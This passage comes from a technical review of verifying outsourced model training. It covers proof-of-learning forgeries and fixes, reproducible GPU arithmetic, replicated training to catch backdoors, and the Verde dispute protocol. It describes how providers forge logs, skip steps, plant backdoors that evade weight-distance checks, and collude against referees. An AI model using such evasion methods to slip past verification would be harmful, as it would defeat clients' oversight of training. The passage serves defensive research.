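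Shorter intervals would help if honest drift were far smaller. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Suliman, Halimi and colleagues replayed single steps of four small networks and found L2 errors of at most about 0.000001 in 32-bit arithmetic. Over 78,000 steps, these would add up to less than 0.1, which is probably much less than the distance from random to trained weights. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the largest error was about 0.0006, which would add up to about 47 over the same number of steps.

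Such tight tolerances are also hard to set. Suliman and colleagues replayed the training of a small digit classifier and found errors of around 10⁻⁸ on the GPU that had trained it, and up to 10⁻⁶ when they switched between an RTX 4090 and a V100. A verifier that calibrated the tolerance on its own GPU could therefore reject an honest provider that used a different one. Storage is another obstacle. Srivastava and colleagues estimated that comparing the weights at every step takes over 140 times the storage of their own method and still leaves some error.

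**Tolerances that tighten over training** would follow the honest error as it shrinks. Zhang and colleagues suggested them and immediately gave the answer to them: the thief can place the later checkpoints closer together. Fang and colleagues proposed tying the tolerance to the size of the movement instead. Let g be the movement between two logged checkpoints and g′ the movement in the replay. The verifier accepts the interval only if

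‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

With a near-zero learning rate, g′ is almost zero, so the right-hand side is too, and the invented movement g fails the check. With α set to 1, the check rejected this forgery and the altered images. It accepted honest runs in all five trials, even with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual.

An α of 1 is still loose, because it allows an angle of up to 60 degrees between the two movements and would let a lazy worker skip nearly half of every interval. Suppose the worker skips a fraction f of the steps, and measure lengths as fractions of the full movement. If all the steps point the same way, the missing movement has length f and the recorded one 1 − f, so the interval passes whenever f is below one half. If the steps are equal in length and at right angles to one another, the lengths are √f and √(1 − f), which gives the same limit. A client paying for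 the work would need a much smaller α, but honest drift again limits how small it can be.

Selecting the intervals to check at random defeats the oversized decoys. If the verifier replays single steps and only five of the 390 in each epoch are genuine, one random pick has about a 98.7% chance of exposing the forgery. Random selection doesn't catch the near-zero learning rate attack, because every interval in that log passes.

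**Committing to the data in advance** increases the computation needed for the altered-data attack, because the thief has to alter every batch before submitting the log, not only the ones the verifier asks for. If the verifier already knows the data set, the attack fails, as Zhang and colleagues conceded. Neither measure helps against a forged log whose data can be random. A published timestamp is more useful in an ownership dispute, because a thief who forges a log after the owner has registered the model will have a later timestamp.

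A commitment does not rule out the batch swaps that Kong and colleagues demonstrated. Suliman and colleagues compared the errors from such swaps with the drift measured in honest training. In 32-bit arithmetic, replacing a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times the honest ones, so a verifier that sets its tolerance from measured drift would detect the swap. Replacing one example in a large batch was harder to detect, and in bfloat16 the error sometimes fell to the level of honest drift. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a scheme for proving that a model no longer depends on certain data, addresses the problem by drawing batches with publicly verifiable randomness, so the trainer cannot choose which examples go into them.

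Testing the accuracy of intermediate checkpoints does little to expose a forgery, because Zhang and colleagues could make the accuracy of their forged checkpoints rise much as it does in an honest run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) similarly reports that with GPT-2, a small language model, an attacker can hide irregularities in the loss by choosing the points on the line carefully.

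### What a proof of security would need

Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently prove proof-of-learning robust, and traced the difficulty to open problems in learning theory. One problem is how to set the tolerance. They proved that any required rate of accepting honest steps sets a minimum tolerance, and any limit on accepted forgeries sets a maximum. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no tolerance meets both requirements. To find either value, the verifier would have to know how the noise behaves at each checkpoint, which varies with the hardware, the software and the stage of training. Choosing a few intervals whose validity would establish that of all the others raises a similar problem, because it requires knowing how the updates in a run depend on one another.

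All the successful spoofs above are invalid logs that the verifier accepts. Even a perfect replay check would accept a valid log, made of real training steps that end at the stolen weights, and an attacker might find one with less computation than honest training takes. Fang and colleagues call a method of finding such a log c-cheap if its expected computation is less than c times that of honest training, for some c less than 1. Security against valid forgeries means that no such method exists.

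The researchers looked for a way to get from fresh weights to the stolen ones with less computation than honest training, but did not find one. Starting from fresh weights, they computed the update that each training example would cause on its own, and none brought the model closer to the stolen weights. The result was the same after 200 epochs of training. A batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so reordering the data is unlikely to help. They also tried a modified optimizer that combined past updates to move toward the stolen weights. It closed part of the distance, but was still far away after using as much computation as honest training. They believe no method that takes less computation exists at present, though a better understanding of optimization could lead to one.

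### Later schemes

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that the vulnerability in replay-based schemes had still not been fixed. They also broke an alternative that checks a log's statistics without looking at the data. That scheme relies on honest checkpoints being closer together than forged ones, but in their test the largest gap was 0.021 in the honest log and 0.019 in the forged one.

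In their own scheme, the verifier uses the log to construct artificial images that would push a model along the logged path, trains new networks on them and measures those networks' accuracy on real images. A forged path should contain less information about real data and so produce worse images. With the largest sets of artificial images, the honest log scored between 1.07 and 1.41 times as high as the best forgery on all six combinations of network and data set. With smaller sets, a forgery often scored higher. Because the method ranks rival logs, it suits disputes over ownership but doesn't help a client with a single provider, who has only one log.

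Other designs link the stages of training. *PoLO* (2025) divides the run into segments and embeds a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, in the model at each one. Each watermark depends on a hash of the previous segment's result, so a forger cannot prepare the segments separately. *SEDULity* (2025), designed for blockchains, derives the random seed for training from the previous block, so a model trained beforehand is of no use, and forging a proof should be at least as hard as training. That argument relies on matching hashes of the weights, which honest machines produce only if their weights agree on every bit. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues still listed attack-resistant proof-of-learning as an open problem.

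### When the client sets the terms

Most of these forgeries rely on choices that are open to a thief but not to a hired provider. In an ownership dispute, the claimant writes the whole log, including the data, learning rates and number of steps, and the protocol cannot establish that those settings are the right ones. A client who orders a training run fixes them in advance, and the verifier replays the run with the client's values. Altered images would not match the client's copies, and a near-zero learning rate, rearranged starting weights or oversized decoy steps would not match the order. The provider also has no finished model to interpolate towards, unless it produces one by a form of training that takes less compute.

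A provider can still get away with skipping part of the training. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) lists six kinds of attack on its own variant of proof-of-learning and gives a success rate of zero for all but one, in which the provider trains only some of the stages. The other five spoil every stage, so the verifier can detect them by replaying any single stage. In the paper's experiments, the verifier replayed 50 of 1,000 epochs, which took 6.1% of the training time. A provider who skipped 1% of the epochs would escape such a check about 60% of the time. Predictable selection of the stages to replay also remains a problem.

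If the tolerance is wider than the distance the weights normally move between checkpoints, the provider can copy the old weights forward without training. Tying the tolerance to that distance stops plain copying, but a provider can still pass by doing a little over half the steps.

Providers who want to change the model have more options left than those who want to save work. They can train on undeclared data as well as the agreed batches. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* notes that a few random replays will probably reveal this if it continues through much of the run, but a short burst can fall between the replayed intervals. Providers can also keep each change small enough to look like drift. In 2026, Su and colleagues used this method to get targeted changes past a weight-distance check, and they succeeded more often when the replayed intervals were longer.

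## Making GPU arithmetic give the same bits everywhere

Most spoofs of proof-of-learning exploited the verifier's tolerance for numerical differences, which is needed only because honest machines can get different results from the same computation. If training were bitwise reproducible, the verifier could compare hashes instead, but someone would first have to find and remove every source of these differences.

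### Where the bits diverge

The largest source of differences in the bits is the order of long sums, which depends on the kernel the library chooses for the chip. Kernels multiply matrices in blocks called tiles, and a different tile size groups the additions differently. Some kernels use atomic additions, in which each thread adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order then depends on timing and can change between two runs on the same machine. A library update can also bring in different kernels and change the order.

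Other differences would remain even if every machine added in the same order:

- A chip can compute a × b + c with one rounding at the end, or round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Compilers make different choices for different chips.
- Apple GPUs replace subnormals, which are numbers extremely close to zero, with zero. Nvidia GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default.
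- Chip makers don't have to round exp, tanh and 1/√x correctly, so their mathematical libraries give different answers, as *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) points out.
- The same random seed can produce different random numbers. Srivastava and colleagues compared five Nvidia GPUs and got identical lists of up to 40,960 numbers. At 40,961, an older GPU deviated from the rest, and at 69,633 another one did.

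Tensor cores also differ between chip generations. In *Hawkeye* (2026), Badash, Boneh and colleagues identified the differences by running specially chosen numbers through them. Nvidia's Ampere chips add the first eight products to the running total, cut off the excess digits, and then add the next eight. The newer Hopper chips add all sixteen at once and keep one more binary digit. On Ampere, 1 − 1 + 2⁻²⁵ came out as 0, and the extra digit on Hopper should preserve the small term. Tensor cores can also affect programs written for 32-bit arithmetic. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Nvidia's GPUs typically run 32-bit multiplications in a shorter format called TF32 unless the programmer turns it off.

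Training on several GPUs also requires sums across GPUs. In data parallelism, each GPU computes a gradient from its share of the batch, and a collective operation called all-reduce adds the gradients. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that communication libraries such as Nvidia's NCCL choose the order of addition based on the message size, the number of GPUs and the network layout. Moving a run from eight GPUs to sixteen therefore changes the result, even if all the GPUs are the same model.

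PyTorch has a "deterministic" setting that replaces operations whose results vary between runs and raises an error if it has no replacement. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* notes that the guarantee covers only one release of PyTorch on one platform. The setting makes a machine repeat its own order of additions but doesn't make a different GPU use that order. Even on the same hardware, the result can change with the workload. With the setting on, Rhyner and colleagues got identical answers when they repeated a test in which the language model Qwen3-8B answered 32 questions one at a time. Processing the questions in groups of four changed 3 of the 32 answers, and spreading those groups over four GPUs changed 7.

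### Recording the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues let GPUs add numbers in any order and remove the resulting differences by rounding. The provider computes each layer in 64-bit numbers and rounds the output to 32 bits. Two GPUs usually differ only in the last digits of the 64-bit result, so both round to the same 32-bit number. The method fails when the two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

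For a simpler example, suppose both nodes round to whole numbers, and the provider computes 7.4998 while the verifier computes 7.5001. The provider rounds to 7 and the verifier to 8, so a difference of 0.0003 becomes a difference of 1. To prevent this, the provider logs that it rounded down. The verifier, which would have rounded up, follows the log and also gets 7.

The provider logs a rounding direction only if its value is further than a threshold from the number it rounds to, and otherwise writes "ignore". Logging every direction would cause errors. If the provider computes 7.0001 and the verifier 6.9999, both should get 7, the provider by rounding down and the verifier by rounding up, but a log entry of "down" would make the verifier round to 6. With a threshold of 0.25, the provider logs "down" for 7.4998 and "ignore" for 7.0001. The threshold must be larger than the largest difference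 between values computed honestly on different GPUs, and below one half by at least that difference.

The method worked for every pairing of three Nvidia GPUs (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti). The verifier's weights matched the provider's exactly after full training of ResNet-50 (23 million weights) and after fine-tuning GPT-2. Rounding without the log did not stop the runs from diverging.

Arun and colleagues write that the method takes 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time and produces 18 megabytes of log per step for a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. Srivastava and colleagues, in the original paper, report the same time for the provider and 1.3 to 1.7 times for the verifier, but the GPT-2 they tested had 117 million weights. Their compressed log was 18 megabytes per step when they rounded slightly more coarsely than 32 bits, and 20 megabytes at 32 bits.

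Both the slowdown and the log size would probably be greater in practice. The unmodified ResNet-50 step took 24 seconds, which is very slow for a batch of 64 small images in 32-bit arithmetic. The paper does not state the precision of that baseline. If it was a 64-bit run, the reported slowdown excludes the extra time from moving to 64 bits. The log grows with the number of tokens in a batch. GPT-2 processed 512 tokens per step, and its log was about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a pre-training batch of 4 million tokens would produce a log of around 140 gigabytes per step, even for this small model.

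For ResNet-50, the provider logged about 456 million decisions per step, but the verifier needed only about 25 of them. Rounding more coarsely, to the equivalent of 27 bits or fewer, removed the need for corrections in these tests. Nobody has shown that this would hold for other models or GPUs. Arun and colleagues object more generally that nothing guarantees the differences between GPUs will stay within the extra digits.

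A dishonest provider could also falsify the log. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would only let it choose among models that differ in a few borderline roundings, which is too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor. Their argument holds if the verifier follows the log only for borderline values. But in the published pseudocode, the verifier follows any logged direction that contradicts its own rounding, without checking how close its value is to the boundary. This would let a provider shift many more values by one unit in the last digit, though a check for closeness should be easy to add.

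### Fixing the order of every sum

Arun and colleagues took the other approach and made every GPU add in the same order, using their library RepOps ("reproducible operators"). They work at Gensyn, which is building a network of rented computers whose operators don't trust one another. Their protocol settles disputes between providers by comparing hashes, so honest providers must produce identical bits.

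To multiply matrix A by matrix B, a program runs three nested loops:

```
for each row i of A:            (any order)
    for each column j of B:     (any order)
        total = 0
        for k = 1, 2, ..., K:   (always this order)
            total = total + A[i,k] × B[k,j]
        C[i,j] = total
```

Each pass through the two outer loops produces a different entry of the result. The entries don't depend on one another, so the GPU can compute them in any order or all at once. Only the innermost loop adds numbers, and RepOps always adds the products in order, from first to last. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as exp and tanh.

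This leaves plenty of parallel work if the matrices are large. A result with 4,096 rows and columns has about 17 million entries, each of which a separate thread can compute. A result with 256 rows and columns has only 65,536, and RepOps took around 200% longer than the standard library at that size. For large matrices, the benchmark section gives an overhead of 60–70% on an RTX 3090 and about 35% on a T4. (The paper's summaries put it at under 30% in one place and 30–60% in another.)

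The overhead for training varied much more:

| Model and task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights), training | T4 | 258% |
| DistilBERT, training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama-1B, training | T4 | 374% |
| Llama-1B, training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama-8B, LoRA fine-tuning | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. Arun and colleagues attribute DistilBERT's results to its smaller matrices and to several operations they had not optimized. They attribute Llama-1B's poor result on the T4 to that GPU's smaller and slower memory.

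The comparison used PyTorch in 32-bit arithmetic, the only precision RepOps then supported. Large models usually train in 16 bits or fewer on tensor cores, which Badash and colleagues estimate are ten or more times as fast as a GPU's ordinary cores for some calculations. RepOps was therefore probably much slower relative to normal practice than the table suggests. At publication it also worked on only one GPU at a time, and the benchmarks covered only Nvidia hardware. Microsoft's RepDL, an earlier open-source library that also fixes the order of operations, had similar limits. Rhyner and colleagues list it as tested in 32-bit arithmetic, with no overhead figure reported.

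### From one GPU to forty-eight

Gensyn has since removed most of these limits. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes using RepOps to train a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. The run took about four weeks on 48 H100 GPUs, eight per machine. The library now supports Nvidia and Apple GPUs as well as CPUs.

Where chips behave differently, RepOps matches the behavior of the least capable one. Apple GPUs discard subnormals, so RepOps discards them everywhere. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result does not depend on how a GPU divides the work. The training data form one fixed sequence of text segments, which the GPUs take in turn. Each step therefore uses the same segments however many GPUs there are, although the number of GPUs affects which one processes a given segment.

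Combining the gradients also needs a fixed order. Within each machine, the software adds the eight GPUs' gradients in ascending order. It then adds the totals from the six machines in pairs:

((g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄)) + (g₅ + g₆)

A verifier with a single GPU can compute the 48 gradients one after another and add them in exactly this order, so it does not need a cluster to check a step.

Most of the large matrix multiplications used 8-bit integers. Adding integers involves no rounding, so tensor cores can add the products in any order and get the same total. RepOps could also run the model in bfloat16 (BF16), but that was considerably slower. The table gives the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured, in tokens per second.

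| Setup | One machine (8 GPUs) | Six machines (48 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, BF16 | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, BF16 | 23,600 | 129,100 |
| RepOps, 8-bit | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, hashing every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

The paper estimates that reproducible training takes about five times as long as optimized PyTorch, not counting hashing. The actual run hashed the training state at every step, so PyTorch would have been about 6.7 times as fast on the same 48 GPUs. The gap might be wider on a cluster with a faster network, because the slow connections between machines slowed PyTorch more than RepOps. The 8-bit arithmetic also affected the model, whose final loss was about 0.2 higher than that of a comparison run in BF16.

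There is good evidence that the run was repeatable. Engineering problems split training into seven stretches, each restarted from an earlier checkpoint, and the team used the hashes of the repeated steps to validate the restarts. There is less evidence that the run can be replayed on other hardware. Donaghy and colleagues released software for auditing any step on a single device, but Rhyner and colleagues point out that the paper does not report a replay on a different number of devices.

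Such an audit is practical for a few steps. At the speed measured on one machine, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step of 4.7 million tokens. The published checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so an auditor who has only those may need about a day to reach and check a given step. Replaying the whole run on one GPU would take more than two years, so the project invites many volunteers to check different steps.

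Gensyn also uses RepOps for inference, which means running a finished model. *Introducing REE*, by Ortega, Decker and Boneville, describes a packaged version for inference only, not training. It issues a receipt linking an answer to the model, prompt and settings, so that someone else can rerun the job and compare the answers.

### Imitating the chip, or adding without rounding

RepOps slows the provider down for the whole run, although the verifier may replay only a small part of it. Badash and colleagues move the extra computation to the verifier. The provider uses its GPU's normal tensor cores, and the verifier simulates that GPU's arithmetic in software on a CPU. Their simulator reproduced every bit in 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices and in products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. So far it handles only matrix multiplication, in 16-bit and 8-bit formats on three generations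 of Nvidia GPU. Checking a training step would also require simulating attention and every other operation, and the verifier has to know which GPU the provider used.

Rhyner and colleagues make the sums exact, so the order of addition doesn't matter. They use MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign, multiplied by a power of two shared across a block of 32 numbers. In units of half that power of two, every number is a whole number no larger than 12, and every product is no larger than 144. The GPU adds the products in a 32-bit format that holds whole numbers up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, without rounding. If all the blocks share the same power of two, the GPU can add more than 116,000 products without exceeding that limit, so it gets the same result in any order.

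Blocks with different powers of two use up the 24 available digits faster. CertiSum therefore checks a quick upper bound on each sum and, if the bound is too high, recomputes the sum by a slower exact method. In a test on educational web text, 99.2% of the results fit in 24 digits, but the quick bound can't confirm all of those cases, so more than 0.8% of the sums need the slower method. The software sends attention and nearly all the weight-gradient multiplications straight to the slower method, which handled 46–68% of the matrix arithmetic.

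Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia GPUs, and the weights and optimizer values matched bit for bit. With the manufacturers' own software, the losses differed from the first step. In another test, on AMD hardware, they changed the number of GPUs and the division of work every 40 steps and still got the same result as on a single GPU. On models with 8 to 14 billion weights, making the arithmetic exact lengthened each step by 11.8–60.5% at the larger input sizes and by up to 77.3% at the smaller ones. At the larger sizes, CertiSum was still at least as fast as ordinary BF16 training. But the tests used at most four GPUs, and 200 steps is too few to show how good a fully trained model would be.

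### Whether exact checking is practical now

Exact checking already adds little overhead if the verifier can rent the same GPUs as the provider, install the same software and divide the work in the same way. Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of 2% for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, Nvidia's training framework. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end. A client who hires a large cloud company could probably meet these conditions, though replaying one step of a run that used thousands of GPUs might require briefly renting thousands.

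Exact checking works on a network of mixed machines, but it is slow. The only long run that tried it trained a model with 1.6 billion weights and was several times slower than normal training. Few clients would accept that for a larger model, especially when the verifier could tolerate a measured amount of drift instead. Su and colleagues take this second approach and report 4.75 times less added computation than with a method based on deterministic replay.

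Exact arithmetic may become more attractive as training moves to fewer bits. Lower precision seems likely to make drift harder to tolerate. When Rhyner and colleagues split a model across four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed in 4-bit arithmetic as in BF16. Exact sums also take less computation with shorter numbers. If CertiSum's overhead stays as low over long runs on large clusters, a client could have exact checks across different GPUs for less than twice the cost of ordinary 4-bit training.

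## Several providers and a weak referee: Verde

Exact arithmetic lets a verifier compare two results by their hashes, but somebody still has to produce the second result. A client without GPUs can't replay even a short stretch of a large run. It can instead pay several providers to do the same job and compare their results.

### Taking a vote

The simplest rule is to accept whatever answer most of the providers return. Suppose one provider in ten cheats, and the cheats all return the same false answer, which is the worst case for the client. If the client picks three providers at random, the false answer wins whenever at least two of them are cheats. The probability of that is

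3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or about 3%. Five providers bring it down to about 0.9%, at five times the price of the training.

These figures assume that providers go wrong independently of one another, which may not be true. One company can register several providers under different names, and separate companies can rent machines in the same compromised data centre. A fault in shared software would also give them all the same wrong answer. In such cases extra votes cost money and add little protection.

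### Comparing models that don't match exactly

A vote on hashes works only if honest providers return identical bits. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) avoids that requirement by comparing how the returned models behave. Its method, RTTD, is meant for a client who fears a backdoor. Tools that search a finished model for backdoors are easy to evade. One well-known tool missed half of the tampered models when the attacker trained on the backdoored examples at a hundredth of the normal learning rate.

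In RTTD, one primary provider carries out the whole run in sub-runs of k steps and returns the weights after each. For some sub-runs, the client also sends the starting weights to the other n − 1 providers, who train for the same k steps. Honest providers may use different random seeds and data orders, so their models differ a little. A provider that plants a backdoor is also training its model on a second task, so that model should differ more.

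The client then measures the distance between every pair of returned models. If it assumes that at least h providers are honest, then h(h − 1)/2 of these distances are between honest models and should be nearly equal. The client sorts the distances and finds the group of that size with the smallest variance. It uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to decide whether h − 1 of the primary's own distances could belong to that group. If they could not, it treats the primary as malicious.

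Measuring the distance between models' weights proved unsafe, because a provider can plant a backdoor with a low learning rate and keep its weights close to everyone else's. Jia and colleagues preferred a distance measure called Zest, which hides parts of some reference images and records which parts affect each model's answer. They tested attackers who knew about Zest and trained the backdoored model to imitate an honest copy. The resulting models were closer to the honest ones but stayed outside the honest group.

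In the main tests, eight honest providers and eight malicious ones trained image classifiers, and each malicious provider added its own backdoor. Over 15 runs, RTTD judged 239 of the 240 providers correctly, or 99.6%. The abstract reports 99.6% as the share of malicious providers identified, but the results table shows that RTTD caught every malicious provider and wrongly accused one honest one. In a smaller test, five providers trained BERT, a language model, to classify news articles, and RTTD judged all five correctly. Zest works only on classifiers, so checking a model that writes text would need a different measure.

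RTTD needed about six honest providers to stay above 95% accuracy, whether there were 8 providers or 22. So an honest minority can be enough, but only because each malicious provider used a different backdoor. If the malicious providers share a backdoor, their models form their own tight group. Jia and colleagues warn that many verdicts could then be wrong once there are as many colluders as honest providers.

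Replication adds m·k·(n − 1) training steps, where m is the number of sub-runs the client replicates. For an image run with 45 sub-runs, replicating five of them on five extra providers would increase the number of training steps by 5 × 5/45, or 56%, and would have an 11% chance of covering a backdoor planted in a single sub-run. Replicating all 45 would add 500%. The client's odds are probably somewhat better in practice, because models tend to forget a backdoor that the attacker doesn't keep reinforcing.

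The experiments tested backdoors but not skipped work. A model trained for 1,900 of its 2,000 steps should behave much like one trained for all 2,000, so RTTD would probably accept it.

### Finding the step where two runs part

A client with only two providers has no majority if they disagree. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2012), in *Two protocols for delegation of computation*, studied a weak client who gives a job to two or more servers and gets the correct answer as long as at least one is honest. This approach, called refereed delegation, needs a referee with only a little computing power, so the client can act as the referee.

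In the method that Verde builds on, both providers run the same sequence of steps from the same starting state. If they finish in different states, there must be a step that they entered with the same state and left with different ones. That step has only one correct result, so at least one provider got it wrong. The referee can find out which by redoing that step alone.

To find the step, the referee asks both providers for the hash of their state halfway through. If the hashes match, the disagreement arose in the second half; otherwise, it arose in the first. The referee repeats this within that half until one step remains, which takes 13 rounds for a program of 8,000 steps.

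Sending false hashes does not help a dishonest provider. The honest provider's hashes all come from the true run, so at the first hash where the two differ, the dishonest provider is claiming that a correct state leads to an incorrect one. The referee will find the error when it computes that step itself.

*Refereed Delegation of Computation* (2013), by the same three researchers, adapted the idea to ordinary PC processors. They built a prototype for Windows programs called Quin, ran it on commercial cloud servers, and found it efficient for both the servers and the client. Arun and colleagues describe refereed delegation as the foundation of TrueBit, Arbitrum and Optimism, which move computation off a blockchain to save money. The blockchain accepts a result unless somebody disputes it, in which case a program on the blockchain acts as referee. The referee has little to compute, which helps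 because computing on a blockchain is very expensive.

### Phase one: the training step

Verde, the protocol by Arun and colleagues, applies refereed delegation to neural networks. Training makes this harder because the state is huge and a single step is a large computation. Verde therefore searches first for the disputed step and then within that step.

Hashing the state after every step would take too long. Each hash of an 8-billion-weight model with its Adam values takes 15 seconds, so 8,000 steps would need 33 hours of hashing. Providers instead save a limited number of checkpoints during training and produce more only if there is a dispute. With 8,000 steps and 20 hashes per round, a dispute might go as follows.

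1. Each provider has saved a checkpoint every 400 steps, and now sends the 20 hashes. The first 13 match and the fourteenth does not, so the providers parted between steps 5,200 and 5,600.
2. Each provider reloads its checkpoint from step 5,200, repeats the next 400 steps and sends a hash for every twentieth one. The first mismatch is at step 5,340.
3. Each provider repeats the 20 steps from 5,320 and sends a hash for every step. The hashes match at step 5,326 and differ at step 5,327.

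After three rounds the referee knows that step 5,327 is in dispute. Each provider has repeated 420 steps, and it will repeat the disputed step once more in phase two. As a share of the run, that is

1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 = 421/8,000

or about 5.3%. If the referee halved the stretch each time instead, the sum would be 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, and the providers would repeat nearly the whole run. Hashes are only 32 bytes long, so sending 20 at once costs almost nothing.

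Saving more checkpoints reduces the repeated work but takes more storage. The table shows the trade-off for a model with 8 billion weights stored as 32-bit numbers and a run of 8,000 steps.

| Checkpoints saved | Share of run repeated in a dispute | Storage, weights only | Storage, weights and Adam values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3% | 640 GB | 1.9 TB |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.2 TB | 9.6 TB |

Arun and colleagues estimate that 20 checkpoints take "a few hundred gigabytes" and 100 take a few terabytes, counting only the weights. A provider using Adam also has to save the optimizer's values, so the last column is the realistic one. A data centre can afford this much storage, but perhaps someone renting out a home computer can't. Unlike in proof-of-learning, the provider keeps the checkpoints, and the referee receives only hashes.

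### Phase two: the operator

The referee could settle the dispute by running step 5,327 itself, but it would have to download a 96-gigabyte checkpoint and would need even more memory than that. Phase two avoids most of this work.

A training step consists of many operators, such as matrix multiplications and additions. Each operator takes arrays of numbers, called tensors, and passes new tensors on to later operators. A computation graph lists the operators and the connections between them. Verde's graph covers the whole step, including the gradient calculation and the optimizer's update. Its operators are in a fixed order, with each one after those it depends on.

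Both providers repeat the disputed step and write a record for each operator. The record contains:

- the operators that supply its inputs and receive its outputs;
- the type of operation and its settings;
- a hash of every input tensor;
- a hash of every output tensor.

Each provider hashes its records and sends the referee the list of hashes. The referee finds the first position where the two lists differ and asks both providers for the full record at that position.

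A dishonest provider could give a false hash for step 5,327 in phase one, then send the same list as the honest provider in phase two, so that the referee would find no difference between the lists. Verde prevents this by defining a checkpoint's hash as the root of a Merkle tree built over the operator records of the step that produced the checkpoint. The referee recomputes the root from each list and checks it against the hash that the provider gave in phase one. Two different roots can't come from the same list, so the lists must differ somewhere. The root also commits the provider to the new training state, because the records contain hashes of the updated weights and optimizer values.

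This format probably makes hashing take longer than the 15 seconds quoted above, which covers only the weights and Adam values. A provider also has to hash the intermediate tensors in each step it logs.

What the referee does next depends on how the two records differ.

**The graph structure differs.** One provider has connected the operators wrongly or used the wrong operation. The referee knows which model the client ordered, so it can look up the correct structure without calculating anything.

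If the providers' hashes for an input differ, the referee traces that tensor to its source. If the tensor came from an earlier operator in the same step, the providers have already agreed on that operator's record, so the referee checks which provider's hash matches the output hash in the record. If the tensor is a weight or an optimizer value from the start of the step, the referee asks each provider for a Merkle proof that its hash belongs to the checkpoint they agreed on, which only the provider with the correct hash can supply.

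**An output hash differs.** The providers agree on the operation and its inputs but not on the result. This is the only case in which the referee has to compute. It obtains the input tensors and runs the operator. In most language models, even the largest operator breaks down into matrix-vector multiplications that each need dozens of megabytes of memory. The referee can also split an operator further and search for the part where the providers differ.

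Arun and colleagues estimate that resolving one operator takes about a hundredth of the computation and communication of a whole step. They implemented the dispute protocol, but their published measurements cover RepOps, the library that makes the providers' arithmetic match. They give no timing for a complete dispute.

If more than two providers return different answers, the referee can settle the disputes in pairs. Providers with the same answer count as one.

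### How far the guarantee reaches

With one honest provider and exact arithmetic, Verde detects any deviation that changes the final training state. A single altered token in one of 8,000 batches is enough to start a dispute if it changes one bit of the result. Random replays or a comparison with a tolerance would probably miss that. Detection doesn't depend on knowing how the provider cheats.

Verde is also expensive, because two providers do the full job and both use slower arithmetic. At the 67% overhead measured for Llama-1B on an A100, the client would pay about 3.3 times the cost of ordinary 32-bit training. At the fivefold slowdown estimated for OPEN-1B, it would pay about ten times the cost of optimized training. Cryptographic proofs require far more computation, at least 10,000 times the original by Arun and colleagues' estimate.

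The guarantee does not hold if every provider is dishonest. If they all return the same false answer, there is no dispute, so the referee never acts. If their false answers differ, the referee eliminates all but one and accepts it. Winning a dispute shows only that the opponent was wrong at one point in the run, and the winner may have cheated elsewhere.

If one provider in ten cheats, independently of the others, the chance that two random picks are both dishonest is 1%. A vote among three has a 3% chance of a dishonest majority and needs one more provider. But if one operator secretly controls 30% of a large pool, it will receive both copies of a job about 9% of the time, and it can tell because the two jobs are identical. It can then cheat on only those jobs and never lose a dispute. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that Verde needs a large supply of providers who are unlikely to collude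 or to share a fault, for example by renting from the same data centre. An error in RepOps would also be a shared fault, since it would give every provider the same wrong bits.

A lazy provider may also copy another's answer. If the copied answer is right, the client gets a correct model but pays for a check that never took place. To prevent this, each provider would have to hash its answer together with its own name and a secret random number, and reveal the number only after everyone has submitted a hash. A hash of the answer alone could itself be copied. Providers who cooperate could still share the work.

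The client might hope to save money by paying one provider to train and offering a reward to anyone who proves the result false. The trouble is that checking pays badly when cheating is rare. Let c be the cost of repeating the run, p the probability that the result is false and B the reward. A checker who cares only about money will check if

pB > c

If repeating the run costs $10,000 and one result in a thousand is false, the reward has to exceed $10 million. Successful checking discourages cheating, which makes false results rarer and raises the reward needed. Once checkers lose interest, cheating becomes safe again. A client could occasionally plant false results and pay whoever reports them, which would keep the rate of false results above zero, but somebody still has to fund the checks.

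Verde's basic design avoids this problem by having every provider do the job, whether or not anyone cheats. Arun and colleagues say that providers would need to be paid for the original computation and for taking part in disputes. They leave the payment scheme to future work and suggest BoLD, a dispute protocol for blockchains, as a possible model. They also leave open how a blockchain could act as referee for training, since Ethereum's programming environment has no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

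### What Gensyn has deployed

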